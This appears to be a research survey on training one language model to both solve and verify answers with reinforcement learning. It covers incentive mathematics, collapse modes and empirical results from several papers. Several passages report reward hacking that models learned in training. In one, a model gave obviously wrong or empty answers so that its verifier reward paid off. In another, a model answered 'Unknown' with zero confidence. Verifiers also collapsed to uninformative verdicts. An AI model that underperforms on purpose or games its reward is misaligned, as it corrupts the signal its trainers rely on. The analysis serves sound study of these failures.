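$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r_v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_v \nabla \log \pi(v \mid x, y)\big]}_{\text{verdict term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_v \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{solution term}}.$$

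The verdict term makes rewarded verdicts more likely. The solution term makes a solution more likely if the verdict on it tends to earn a reward, even if the solution is wrong. Training that treats the roles as two players drops the solution term and adjusts solutions only according to the solver's reward.

If the solution term remains, a solver can profit from being obviously wrong. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability $p$, the verifier judges honest attempts correctly with probability $q$, and training also credits the solution with the verifier's reward, multiplied by a weight $w$. An honest attempt then earns $p + wq$ on average. An empty answer earns nothing for correctness, but the verifier is certain to reject it correctly, so it earns $w$. The empty answer pays more when

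$$p < w(1 - q).$$

With $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.6$ and $w = 1$, an honest attempt earns 0.9 and an empty answer earns 1.

But if 30% of honest attempts are correct, a verifier that is right only 60% of the time could do better by rejecting all of them, which would make it right 70% of the time. This raises the average reward for an honest attempt to 1, so the empty answer no longer has an advantage. If the verifier has any real ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, honest attempts earn a higher average reward than empty answers. In general, a verifier that does at least as well as always rejecting has $q \geq 1 - p$, and empty answers then cannot beat honest ones unless $w$ is above 1.

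The verifier must have learned the base rate for the particular problem, though. Suppose the solver is right half the time overall but only 5% of the time on one problem that the verifier does not identify as hard. If the verifier accepts half of the solutions at random, its verdicts are right half the time, and an honest attempt earns 0.55 compared with 1 for an empty answer. The incentive to give an empty answer is greatest on hard problems and early in training, before the verifier has learned how often the solver fails.

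A similar threshold appears when the model states its confidence as a number instead of giving a verdict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, pay 1 for a correct answer and then deduct the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. This deduction is known as the Brier score. If the model is right with probability $p$ and states exactly that confidence, its average reward is

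$$p - p(1 - p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns at most 0, never earns a higher reward. The proof assumes that the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of success. If it is right 30% of the time but its stated confidence is 90%, trying to answer correctly earns −0.27 on average, and giving a wrong answer with zero confidence would be better.

The scoring rule also matters. If the reward uses the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome instead of the Brier score, a model that is right half the time earns $0.5 + \log 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average, even when it reports its confidence honestly. A model that is certain to fail and reports confidence near zero earns more, about 0. With the Brier score, Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several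 paragraphs, their model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for one trained only for correctness, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested giving the deduction a larger weight $k$. The average reward of an honest, well-calibrated attempt becomes $p - kp(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. It is never negative at a weight of 1 or less, but at a weight of 2 a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher average reward on any question that the model would get right less than half the time. The table shows the accuracy of their trained 3-billion-parameter model on the hardest questions in three collections.

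| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| **Brier weight 1** | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| **Brier weight 2** | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

At a weight of 2, the model almost completely stopped trying to solve DeepMath questions, easy or hard, and Tan and colleagues found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did no visible damage on BigMath, although the model got only about a third of the hard questions right and could have received more reward by failing on purpose. A bad incentive makes this collapse possible, but training does not always lead to it.

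*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a model that answers questions about images and then scores its own answers. The model earns a reward when its scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. When Qiu and colleagues added this reward to the correctness reward, the model learned to give obviously wrong answers with very low scores. They then computed a separate advantage for each reward and masked the text, so that the correctness reward affected only the answer and the ranking reward affected only the score. The masks remove the solution term from the equation, but both rewards still change the same weights.

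The damage to the model's answers was smaller than their description of severe degradation suggests. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, the model answered 61.5% of questions correctly with added rewards and 62.4% with separate ones. On AndroidControl, which tests the operation of a phone, it got 71.0% with added rewards and 70.9% with separate ones. The damage to the model's scoring was greater. On AndroidControl, a correct action scored higher than a wrong one in about 73% of comparisons with separate rewards but only 54% with added ones, where guessing would give 50%. The ranking reward may have limited the harm to answers, because it is zero when all eight answers to a question are wrong. Answers that are obviously wrong can therefore raise the reward only when some other answers are correct.

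### Two collapse modes in V1

Singh and colleagues had to deal with similar risks in V1, which trains one model to write programs and to compare them. They add the objectives of the two roles,

$$J = J_{\text{solver}} + \lambda J_{\text{verifier}},$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of verification. Adding objectives in this way is different from crediting every output with the total reward. V1's solutions and verdicts are separate outputs, and each earns only the reward for its own role.

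The verifier reads two solutions to the same problem and gives each a score, which the software converts to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest reward for the score would be $1 - |v - y|$, but Singh and colleagues warn that the verifier could then avoid risk by giving every solution a score that converts to $v = 0.5$. This always earns a reward of 0.5 but doesn't show which solution is better.

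They explain this "safe bet collapse" as the verifier avoiding large errors. A verifier that always gives a score of 0 or 1 earns an average reward equal to the share of solutions it judges correctly, so the middle score earns more only if that share is below one half. This could easily happen early in training, for example if most solutions are wrong and the verifier accepts nearly all of them.

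V1 addresses this with a threshold, rewarding the verifier with $1 - |v - y|$ if its score $v$ is within 0.2 of the true label $y$, and with 0 otherwise. Middle scores therefore always get 0, and a correct solution must be scored at least 0.8 for the verifier to get any reward. The rule also discourages the verifier from reporting uncertainty. Under the Brier score, a model that gives a solution a 50% chance of being correct should report 0.5, but V1's verifier can be rewarded only for a score near 0 or 1.

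Singh and colleagues report that the solver's performance collapsed in practice when they left out the threshold in a variant where the verifier scores one solution at a time. Two players with separate weights would probably not behave this way, because the answer key grades the solver and a lazy verifier takes no reward away from it. The collapse suggests that training on the verifier's reward damaged the solver through their shared weights, although Singh and colleagues do not trace the mechanism.

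They describe the other failure, the "empty solution loop", only as a possibility. If the verifier is trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver might start producing empty or trivially wrong programs, which the verifier can easily reject. Because V1 rewards solutions only for correctness, the verifier's reward could encourage this only indirectly, through the shared weights.

To prevent it, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. If the solver produced only empty programs, there would be no such pairs and so no verification reward. An empty program paired with a correct one would still be easy to judge, so the rule protects more against a complete collapse than occasional careless answers. The rule also means that at least half of the solutions the verifier trains on are correct, and that it gets no practice on problems where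 every attempt failed.

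## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Rewarding each role separately removes the incentive to answer badly, but the solver still has to write a correct solution by chance before the reward can make such solutions more likely.

### Problems the model never solves

Researchers call the recipe that compares several answers to one problem GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the solver is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is mixed in this way with probability

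$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With eight answers, a problem that the solver gets right half the time gives a signal in 99% of groups. If the solver gets it right once in a hundred attempts, the figure falls to about 8%, and for once in a thousand it is below 1%.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls the problems at the bottom of this scale the dead zone. On his collection of hard mathematics problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Beliaev instead gives the solver the opening of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The length of the opening is adjusted during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where the signal is strongest, and the opening is removed before training ends. With the same amount of training compute,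 a model with 0.6 billion weights became more than twice as accurate as it did with ordinary GRPO, and one with 1.7 billion became 1.6 times as accurate. This suggests that the dead zone is partly a product of the training method. However, Beliaev's method needs a worked solution to every problem, whereas SPOC needs only the final answer.

The verifier has an easier start because it chooses between two verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. But it can still get stuck. If it accepts a particular wrong solution 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight verdicts on that solution will contain a rejection.

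Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counting the problems it solves at least once. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarizes earlier work, which found that the trained model solves more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting model solves more with many. On MATH500 and AIME24, the problems that only the trained model could solve were 0–1% of the total, even with up to 1,024 attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that ordinary GRPO can even make a model stop solving problems it occasionally solved before, because rare correct answers seldom appear in a small group of samples.

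*AuXSpec* (2026) is a clear exception. It trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model could solve 33 of about 300 problems only after reinforcement learning, and one problem only before it.

These counts depend on how the test is run. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that a limit on response length can create or hide the point where the starting model overtakes the trained one, because starting models tend to write longer answers and hit the limit more often. A run of failures also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

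### The pull of the starting model

Many training schemes, SPOC among them, also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $a$ an output. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely produced. One reason to keep such a penalty is that models can find loopholes even in automatically checked rewards when it is weak, according to work cited by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

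The penalty changes the equilibrium. The formula that Zhao and colleagues give for the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{Q/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results. In a single round under Corr, the solver's expected reward $Q$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the starting model is correct with probability $p_0$, its correct solutions have a combined weight of $p_0 e^{1/\eta}$ after the multiplication, and its wrong ones keep their weight of $1 - p_0$. The chance of a correct answer at the optimum is therefore

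$$p^* = \frac{p_0\, e^{1/\eta}}{p_0\, e^{1/\eta} + 1 - p_0}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\eta}$, which is about 7 when the weight $\eta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

| Correct before training | Optimum at $\eta = 0.5$ | Optimum at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 76% | over 99.9% |
| **1%** | 7% | 99.6% |
| **One in a million** | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
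| **0** | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an idealisation, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The row above it is more realistic for a problem that is far too hard. Even with a weak penalty, the solver remains almost always wrong on such a problem, and in practice it is extremely unlikely to find a first correct answer.

The same formula applies to the verifier. If it starts out rejecting a certain wrong solution 10% of the time, its best policy rejects that solution 45% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and almost always at a weight of 0.1.

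Zhao and colleagues do not discuss how the penalty affects the equilibrium's uniqueness. Without a penalty, once the solver makes no mistakes, always accepting earns the verifier as much as judging correctly. With a penalty, the solver's best policy gives some probability to every wrong solution that the starting model could write, so the verifier still sees each one occasionally. The formula then gives the verifier exactly one best policy for each of them. The penalty thus makes the equilibrium unique again, but shifts it towards the starting model, so neither role is always right.

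Mroueh analyzes what happens when GRPO is run repeatedly with such a penalty. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gap is 2 when half of the answers are correct and about 10 when 1% are, so training reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare. He proves that if the chance of success starts strictly between 0 and 1, it can only settle at a value higher than where it started. If it starts at zero, it stays there. He proves convergence only when the starting chance is already close to a value where it can settle. For one combination of a strong penalty and a starting chance of 0.1%, the chance of success in his equations never settles.

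Mroueh tested this on a model with half a billion parameters and a penalty weight of 0.1. After one pass through a set of grade-school problems, its average success rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. The model hardly improved on questions it had initially failed in all 50 attempts, as the theory predicts. For the other questions, his formula gives a final success rate of nearly 100%, so training stopped far short of the predicted equilibrium. He attributes the gap to statistical and computational errors. Another likely reason is that the formula describes questions the model trains on, while the test used new ones.

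### What SPOC's verifiers learned

For SPOC, Zhao and colleagues count each trained verifier's verdicts on the solver's first solutions, separately for correct and wrong solutions. The table compares each verifier's accuracy with the accuracy it would have had by always giving the more favourable verdict.

| | Right verdicts | Best constant verdict | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B** | 80.2% | 59.0% (accept) | 70 of 205 |
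| **MATH500, Llama-3.1-70B** | 80.0% | 77.0% (accept) | 100 of 115 |
| **MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B** | 81.8% | 77.8% (accept) | 87 of 111 |
| **AIME24, Llama-3.1-8B** | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 (reject) | 0 of 29 |
| **AIME24, Llama-3.1-70B** | 10 of 30 | 23 of 30 (reject) | 19 of 23 |
| **AIME24, Llama-3.3-70B** | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 (reject) | 19 of 23 |

The three verifiers are about equally accurate on MATH500, but the Llama-3.1-70B verifier accepts 87% of incorrect answers. Its accuracy is only three percentage points higher than it would be if it accepted every answer, compared with 21 points for the 8B verifier.

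The 8B verifier has the highest accuracy in the table, on AIME24, but its verdicts provide no information because it rejected all 30 solutions, including the only correct one. The larger verifiers accepted most of the wrong solutions, so they scored far below what they would have scored by rejecting everything. They seem to have kept a tendency to accept, which works well on easier problems.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so it does not depend on how often the solver is correct. A verifier that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. On MATH500, balanced accuracy is 78% for the 8B verifier, 57% for Llama-3.1-70B and 60% for Llama-3.3-70B. On AIME24, the figures are 50%, 52% and 59% in the same order, but they are very rough because so few of the solutions are correct.

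How far a verdict can be trusted matters more to someone using the model. On AIME24, the Llama-3.1-70B verifier accepted 25 solutions, of which 6 (24%) were correct. Of all its solutions, 23% were correct, so acceptance was almost no evidence that a solution was right. On MATH500, by contrast, it rejected only 15 solutions, and all 15 rejections were right.

None of the three models had therefore reached an equilibrium with correct checks, although the solvers had improved. The incentives may be part of the reason, since the larger solvers produced fewer wrong solutions for the verifier to practise on. The 8B verifier, which saw the most mistakes, learned to reject more of them. But the problems that a 70B solver gets wrong are also harder to judge, and three models are not enough to separate the two explanations. The verifier's ability is also a limit. SPOC trains its verifier on very short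 explanations, and Zhao and colleagues note that a strong verifier that reasons step by step would need its own training.

Even the 8B result may be overstated. A rejection is supposed to trigger a new attempt, but only 79 of the 135 wrong MATH500 solutions counted as rejected were followed by one, and only 7 of 29 on AIME24. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps some responses reached the length limit before the verifier gave a verdict. If only the 79 count as real rejections, the 8B verifier judged 69% of the MATH500 solutions correctly, which is still ten percentage points better than accepting every solution.

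### The gap between solving and checking

Even when training improves a model, its progress usually slows. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this slowdown with equations borrowed from physics. It studies training without an answer key, in which the model writes 16 responses to each problem and scores them itself. The software discards low-scoring responses, picks the remaining one to which the model gives the highest probability (adjusted for length), and trains the model to write responses like it.

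They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response. Solver uncertainty $U_s$ is the average for ordinary responses, and verifier uncertainty $U_v$ is the average for the selected ones. Lower values count as better. The gap between them, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives the improvement of both:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha f(G), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta f(G), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

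Here $t$ is the number of passes through the training problems, the function $f$ grows with the gap, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the two roles improve. The idea is that the model can learn from its own selection only if the selected responses are better than what it usually writes. As the solver learns to write such responses directly, selection adds less, and both roles improve more slowly.

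To solve the equations, Sun and colleagues replace $f(G)$ with a straight line, $kG - b$. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards a limit of $b/k$:

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \frac{b}{k}.$$

Suppose the solver improves three times as fast as the verifier and the gap shrinks from 4 to its limit of 1. Solver uncertainty then falls by 4.5 and verifier uncertainty by 1.5, and training stops there. A larger initial gap would have allowed more progress.

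In this solution, the gap can level off above zero only because the solution approximates $f$ with a straight line. Sun and colleagues assume that $f(0) = 0$ and that $f$ is positive for any larger gap, and under these assumptions the original equations keep shrinking the gap towards zero. For example, if $f(G) = G^2$ and the gap starts at 4, the tangent-line approximation has the gap levelling off at 2, while in the exact solution it falls towards zero ever more slowly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real gaps level off.

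A gap in uncertainty might also persist because the selection favours responses to which the model gives a high probability. As long as the 16 responses differ, the selected one will tend to have lower uncertainty than the average one, even if the model's scores are useless.

Sun and colleagues trained three small Phi models from Microsoft and a Llama model with 3 billion weights for ten passes. Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties closely, explaining over 90% of the variation for Phi-4-mini. This is only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because many processes that level off would produce similar curves. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of three versions of one model at different stages of its development. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning started with the smallest gap and improved most slowly, as the theory predicts.

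Accuracy also rose. On the training problems, Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on grade-school mathematics. But two results that would be progress under the equations show that falling uncertainty does not always mean better answers. For Phi-3.5-mini on competition mathematics, accuracy fell along with uncertainty after several passes. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had selected wrong responses that it was confident in. In one setting, the Llama model's selected responses became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight passes.

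Training also made the responses less varied. The trained models solved more problems than before when given few attempts per problem, but slightly fewer when given many. Sun and colleagues suggest this loss of variety as a reason for the plateau, since it leaves fewer distinct responses to select from. Replacing some of the selected responses with ones from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 raised accuracy on competition mathematics by a further 1 to 3 points, but brought no clear gain on grade-school mathematics, where the models already did well.

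### Local equilibria

The gap model predicts where training will stop, but not whether that point is an equilibrium. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for a solver and a verifier that fill in tax forms. The solver proposes an entry for one line of the form, and the verifier either stays silent or objects with an argument and evidence. If the verifier objects, the solver writes a revised entry and then chooses which of the two entries to submit.

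The DPA-GRPO method uses the answer key to grade both options at each decision, including the one not taken. The verifier earns 1 for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a correct one, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of its two options is right for each entry, so every entry gives it a training signal. The solver earns 1 for submitting a correct entry. If the original and the revision are both wrong, keeping and revising earn the same reward, so the solver learns nothing from that choice.

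Yu and colleagues consider local Nash equilibria, in which neither role can increase its reward by making a small change to its own weights. This condition is weaker than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a large change might still increase the reward, but it suits training that moves in small steps. They prove that in any local equilibrium the verifier never makes the wrong decision and the solver never picks the worse of its two entries, except in situations that have probability zero.

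To prove this, suppose the verifier sometimes stays silent about wrong entries. A small change to its weights could make it object slightly more often in those cases, which would raise its reward, so the original weights were not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the solver's choice between keeping and revising.

One of the two main assumptions is that such a small change always exists. For the reward to rise, the change must also not make the verifier's other decisions worse, so this assumes that the model can tell wrong entries from correct ones. A verifier that cannot detect a mistake cannot object to it more often without also objecting more often to correct entries that look the same.

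The other assumption, called KL-dominance, is that any change that raises the reward raises it by more than it raises the KL penalty. This cannot hold all the way to an error rate of zero, because the added penalty per unit of probability removed from an action grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The tilted equilibrium therefore always leaves a small chance of error. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Yu and colleagues used, this chance would be negligible, since the tilt multiplies the odds of the right decision by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The theorem is too strong as stated, but the correction would hardly matter if training reached the equilibrium.

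The theorem also allows equilibria in which the first entry is wrong. When the solver makes a mistake but the verifier objects and the revision is correct, neither role has made a wrong decision. Yu and colleagues note that ruling this out would require a further assumption, such as a penalty for each objection or revision. The theorem also allows a correct objection followed by two wrong entries if the solver cannot find the right one.

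A second theorem concerns whether training reaches the equilibrium. It assumes, among other things, that the updates shrink at a suitable rate, that random errors average out, and that every kind of decision keeps occurring. Training then follows a smooth path on which each role moves in the direction that most increases its own reward. If it settles at an isolated, stable point, neither role's reward has a slope there. Such a point is only a candidate for a local equilibrium, because the slope is also zero at a local minimum. Yu and colleagues state that their analysis does not guarantee that training reaches a Nash equilibrium. Their training ran for at most 30 steps, while the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many.

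The solver and the verifier each have their own adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to the same kind of underlying model, and training changes only the adapters. Updating the verifier therefore leaves the solver unchanged, so the two-player analysis fits this experiment better than it fits SPOC. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about a fully shared policy.

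The table gives the share of tax-form lines that were correct in the final submission for new tax returns.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 41% | 53% |
| **Best result from training the solver alone** | 52% | 55% |
| **Both roles trained** | 53% | 57% |

Training both roles gave the best results, but by only one or two points, and the verifiers were still far from the behaviour that the theorem requires. The larger model's verifier did not object to a wrong entry on 30% of all lines. Since a little over 40% of the solver's first entries were wrong, it missed roughly 70% of the mistakes. It also objected to about a quarter of the correct entries, although the solver usually kept them. The smaller model's verifier missed about 85% of the mistakes, even though its training signal never ran out. SPOC's Llama-3.1-70B verifier missed a similar share on MATH500.

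## Whether learning to check improves the answers

Even a verifier that misses many mistakes may be worth training if learning to check also makes the model better at solving. Several groups have tested this by using an answer key to train one model to both solve and check, then comparing it with a model trained only to solve.

A two-role model might give better final answers because it solves more problems at the first attempt, because it is better at picking the right answer from several attempts, or because it uses more computation to check and revise its work. Accuracy on a single attempt, with no checking afterwards, shows whether the model has become better at solving. To measure selection, researchers have to give it and the model it is compared with the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

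### The first attempt

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with a method called RISE. At each step, the model answered 1,024 problems eight times each, then judged 128 of its solutions, also eight times each. The comparison models were trained in the same way but without the judging, so RISE used an eighth more outputs. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the model check its first answer and try again only if its verdict was negative. They used the answer key to set the reward for every attempt and every verdict.

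*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO-Verif, a method in which the model writes one verdict on each of its eight solutions, doubling the number of outputs. Verdicts count a fifth as much as solutions in training. Chen and colleagues trained their model alternately on solving and checking, for the same total number of steps as their solving-only model.

The table gives the accuracy of single attempts. Each method has its own set of tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

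| Method | Model | Trained only to solve | Trained in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RISE** | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| **PAG** | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| | Llama3-8B | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| **GRPO-Verif** | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| **Alternating** | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 22.7% |
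| | Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 40.3% |

The two-role model does better in all ten comparisons, so learning to check doesn't seem to harm solving. But six of the ten differences are 1.2 points or less, and some depend on very few problems. Nearly all of RISE's gain for the 3B model, and about four fifths of its gain for the 7B model, comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, RISE changed the accuracy of the three models by −0.7, +0.1 and +0.3 points.

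PAG's gains are smaller against a more similar baseline. Jiang and colleagues also trained models to make two attempts at every problem without a verdict in between. These models' first attempts were correct 62.1%, 33.3% and 35.8% of the time, which reduces PAG's lead to 0.1, 1.8 and 0.5 points. Some of the apparent benefit of checking therefore came from training on second attempts.

More training could also explain part of the gains, because the two-role models in RISE, PAG and GRPO-Verif learned from more outputs than the solving-only models. Chen and colleagues equalised the number of steps but acknowledge that checking needs extra computation. Singh and colleagues controlled for this best, by giving V1's two-role model no more outputs than the solving-only model. The two-role model still solved more problems at the first attempt, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench-v5 (about 8 of 279 problems),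 2.7 on LiveCodeBench-v6 (about 4 of 131) and 8.7 on CodeContests (about 14 of 165). Training the solving-only model for longer with fewer outputs per problem did not improve it.

This is the strongest evidence that a reward for checking can improve a solver, since the two-role model had only half as many solutions to learn from. However, equal numbers of outputs do not guarantee equal computation, because a verdict can be longer or shorter than a program. The experiment also covers only one 4B model and one kind of task. The gain depended on the form of checking, too. V1's verifier compares two programs at a time, and a model that learned the more usual method of judging single programs did about six points worse on CodeContests, which reduces the gain to under three points.

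Learning to check might improve a model's answers by leading it to check its work as it solves. Liu and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The solving-only model answered 222 and "verified" that it is divisible by 2 and 3, but did not check that it ends in 0, as every multiple of 30 must. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked both the final 0 and the sum of the digits. Among the 7B models' responses that mentioned verifying, the RISE model's were correct 6.5 percentage points more often than the solving-only model's. This suggests that learning to check helps, though the two models may have verified their answers on different problems.

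### Practice in only one role

Chen and colleagues also trained models only to check answers, with no reward for solving problems. The table compares how these models and models trained only to solve performed on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Trained only to solve | Trained only to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
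| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

The models that had only practised checking solved about as many problems and wrote much shorter solutions. Judging a solution often means working through the problem again, so a model that practises checking may get practice in solving too.

For the smallest model, though, the solving-only run is a weak baseline. A vote among 32 of the model's answers was correct on 52.2% of MATH500 problems before training, 54.2% after training in solving and 55.2% after training in checking, so training in solving added only two points. Jiang and colleagues started from the same model and raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 53.2% to 61.6% by ordinary training on problems from the same collection as the test. Chen and colleagues' check-only model reached 54.6%. Learning to check matched one run of ordinary training, but a more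 successful run would have done much better.

The two 7B models had similar averages but differed widely on individual benchmarks. The one trained to solve led by 5.6 points on AMC23 and 6.4 on AIME25, while the one trained to check led by 3.8 on MATH500 and 3.1 on AIME24.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to the model noticing its errors in time and skipping pointless rechecks. To test this, they took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes and asked the models to continue. The check-trained model recovered more often than the untrained and solving-trained models, which supports the claim that it notices its errors in time. The difference in length could also arise because solving-only training made solutions longer, which training on verdicts should not do.

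Chen and colleagues got higher average accuracy when they alternated between solving and checking than when they mixed the two within every training step. Alternating gave 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, while mixing gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Both versions use the same rewards and number of steps, so the schedule is the most likely cause of the difference. For the 7B model, mixing was worse than not training the verifier at all. RISE also mixes the roles in every step, yet reports a small gain at that size. By default it devotes only a ninth of its outputs to checking, which may be why the results differ, although Liu and colleagues still saw good results when they raised the amount of checking to match the amount of solving.

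### Whether solving teaches checking

The experimental results conflict more clearly on whether learning to solve improves checking. Chen and colleagues conclude that it does little to improve checking. In the GRPO-Verif experiment, however, ordinary training in solving raised the average checking score from 16.2% to 32.9%, and rewarding verdicts as well raised it only slightly further, to 37.1%.

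The GRPO-Verif figures may say more about the solver than about the verifier. For the model trained in both roles, they are:

| | AMC23 | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solutions correct** | 45.0% | 63.2% | 18.8% | 26.8% |
| **Checking score** | 40.0% | 60.7% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

Wang and colleagues call the checking score accuracy but do not define it. If it is the share of correct verdicts on the model's own solutions, the two rows are close enough to suggest a verifier that accepts nearly everything. Such a verifier becomes more accurate whenever the solver does, even if it gets no better at spotting mistakes. A verifier that rejected every solution would have scored 61.5% on average. The 4.2-point gain from rewarding verdicts is also fragile, because almost all of it comes from six more correct verdicts on AMC23.

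Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every verifier on the same solutions, written by another model.

| Correct verdicts | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The results for the two smaller models support the paper's conclusion. But training the 7B model to solve problems improved its checking nearly as much as training it to check did. Chen and colleagues did not test much larger models, where this small gap may not exist.

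RISE reports by far the largest improvements over solving-only training, with the share of correct verdicts rising from 26.8% to 74.5% for the 1.5B model, from 35.8% to 74.3% for the 3B model and from 46.6% to 69.2% for the 7B model. However, a verifier that always gave whichever verdict was more common on each test could have averaged up to 77%, 72% and 69%. The exact figures depend on how many answers lacked the required format, which RISE grades separately. Much of the improvement on hard tests therefore comes from no longer accepting every answer. But on MATH500 the three verifiers beat the best such constant verdict by 21, 17 and 9 points, so they had also learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

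PAG provides the clearest evidence of this skill because Jiang and colleagues report results for right and wrong answers separately. On MATH500, the trained 1.5B model accepted 91% of its correct answers and rejected 66% of its wrong ones. The 7B model accepted 94% and rejected 76%, for a balanced accuracy of 85%, compared with 57% for SPOC's Llama-3.1-70B verifier on the same test. The 1.5B model's share of correct verdicts reportedly rose from 30% to 82%, but this exaggerates what it learned about mathematics. Before training, it accepted 53% of correct answers and rejected 4% of wrong ones, which is worse than chance, presumably because many of its outputs contained no usable verdict. Training on answers alone did not produce the same skill. The 1.5B and 7B models rejected only 0.4% and 15% of their wrong answers when trained with SCoRe, an earlier method that has the model attempt every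 problem twice but does not reward verdicts. PAG's reward for verdicts therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also isolated the effect of crediting each output only with its own reward. When they let rewards for later attempts count towards the preceding verdict, the verifier learned to call every answer wrong. As in the calculation for SPOC, rejecting a correct answer could bring more reward because it led to another attempt.

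### Choosing among several answers

A good verifier can raise accuracy without improving the solver. The software samples several answers, has the model check each one, and submits the answer with the best score. Singh and colleagues argue that the model should compare answers in pairs when it is used to choose among them.

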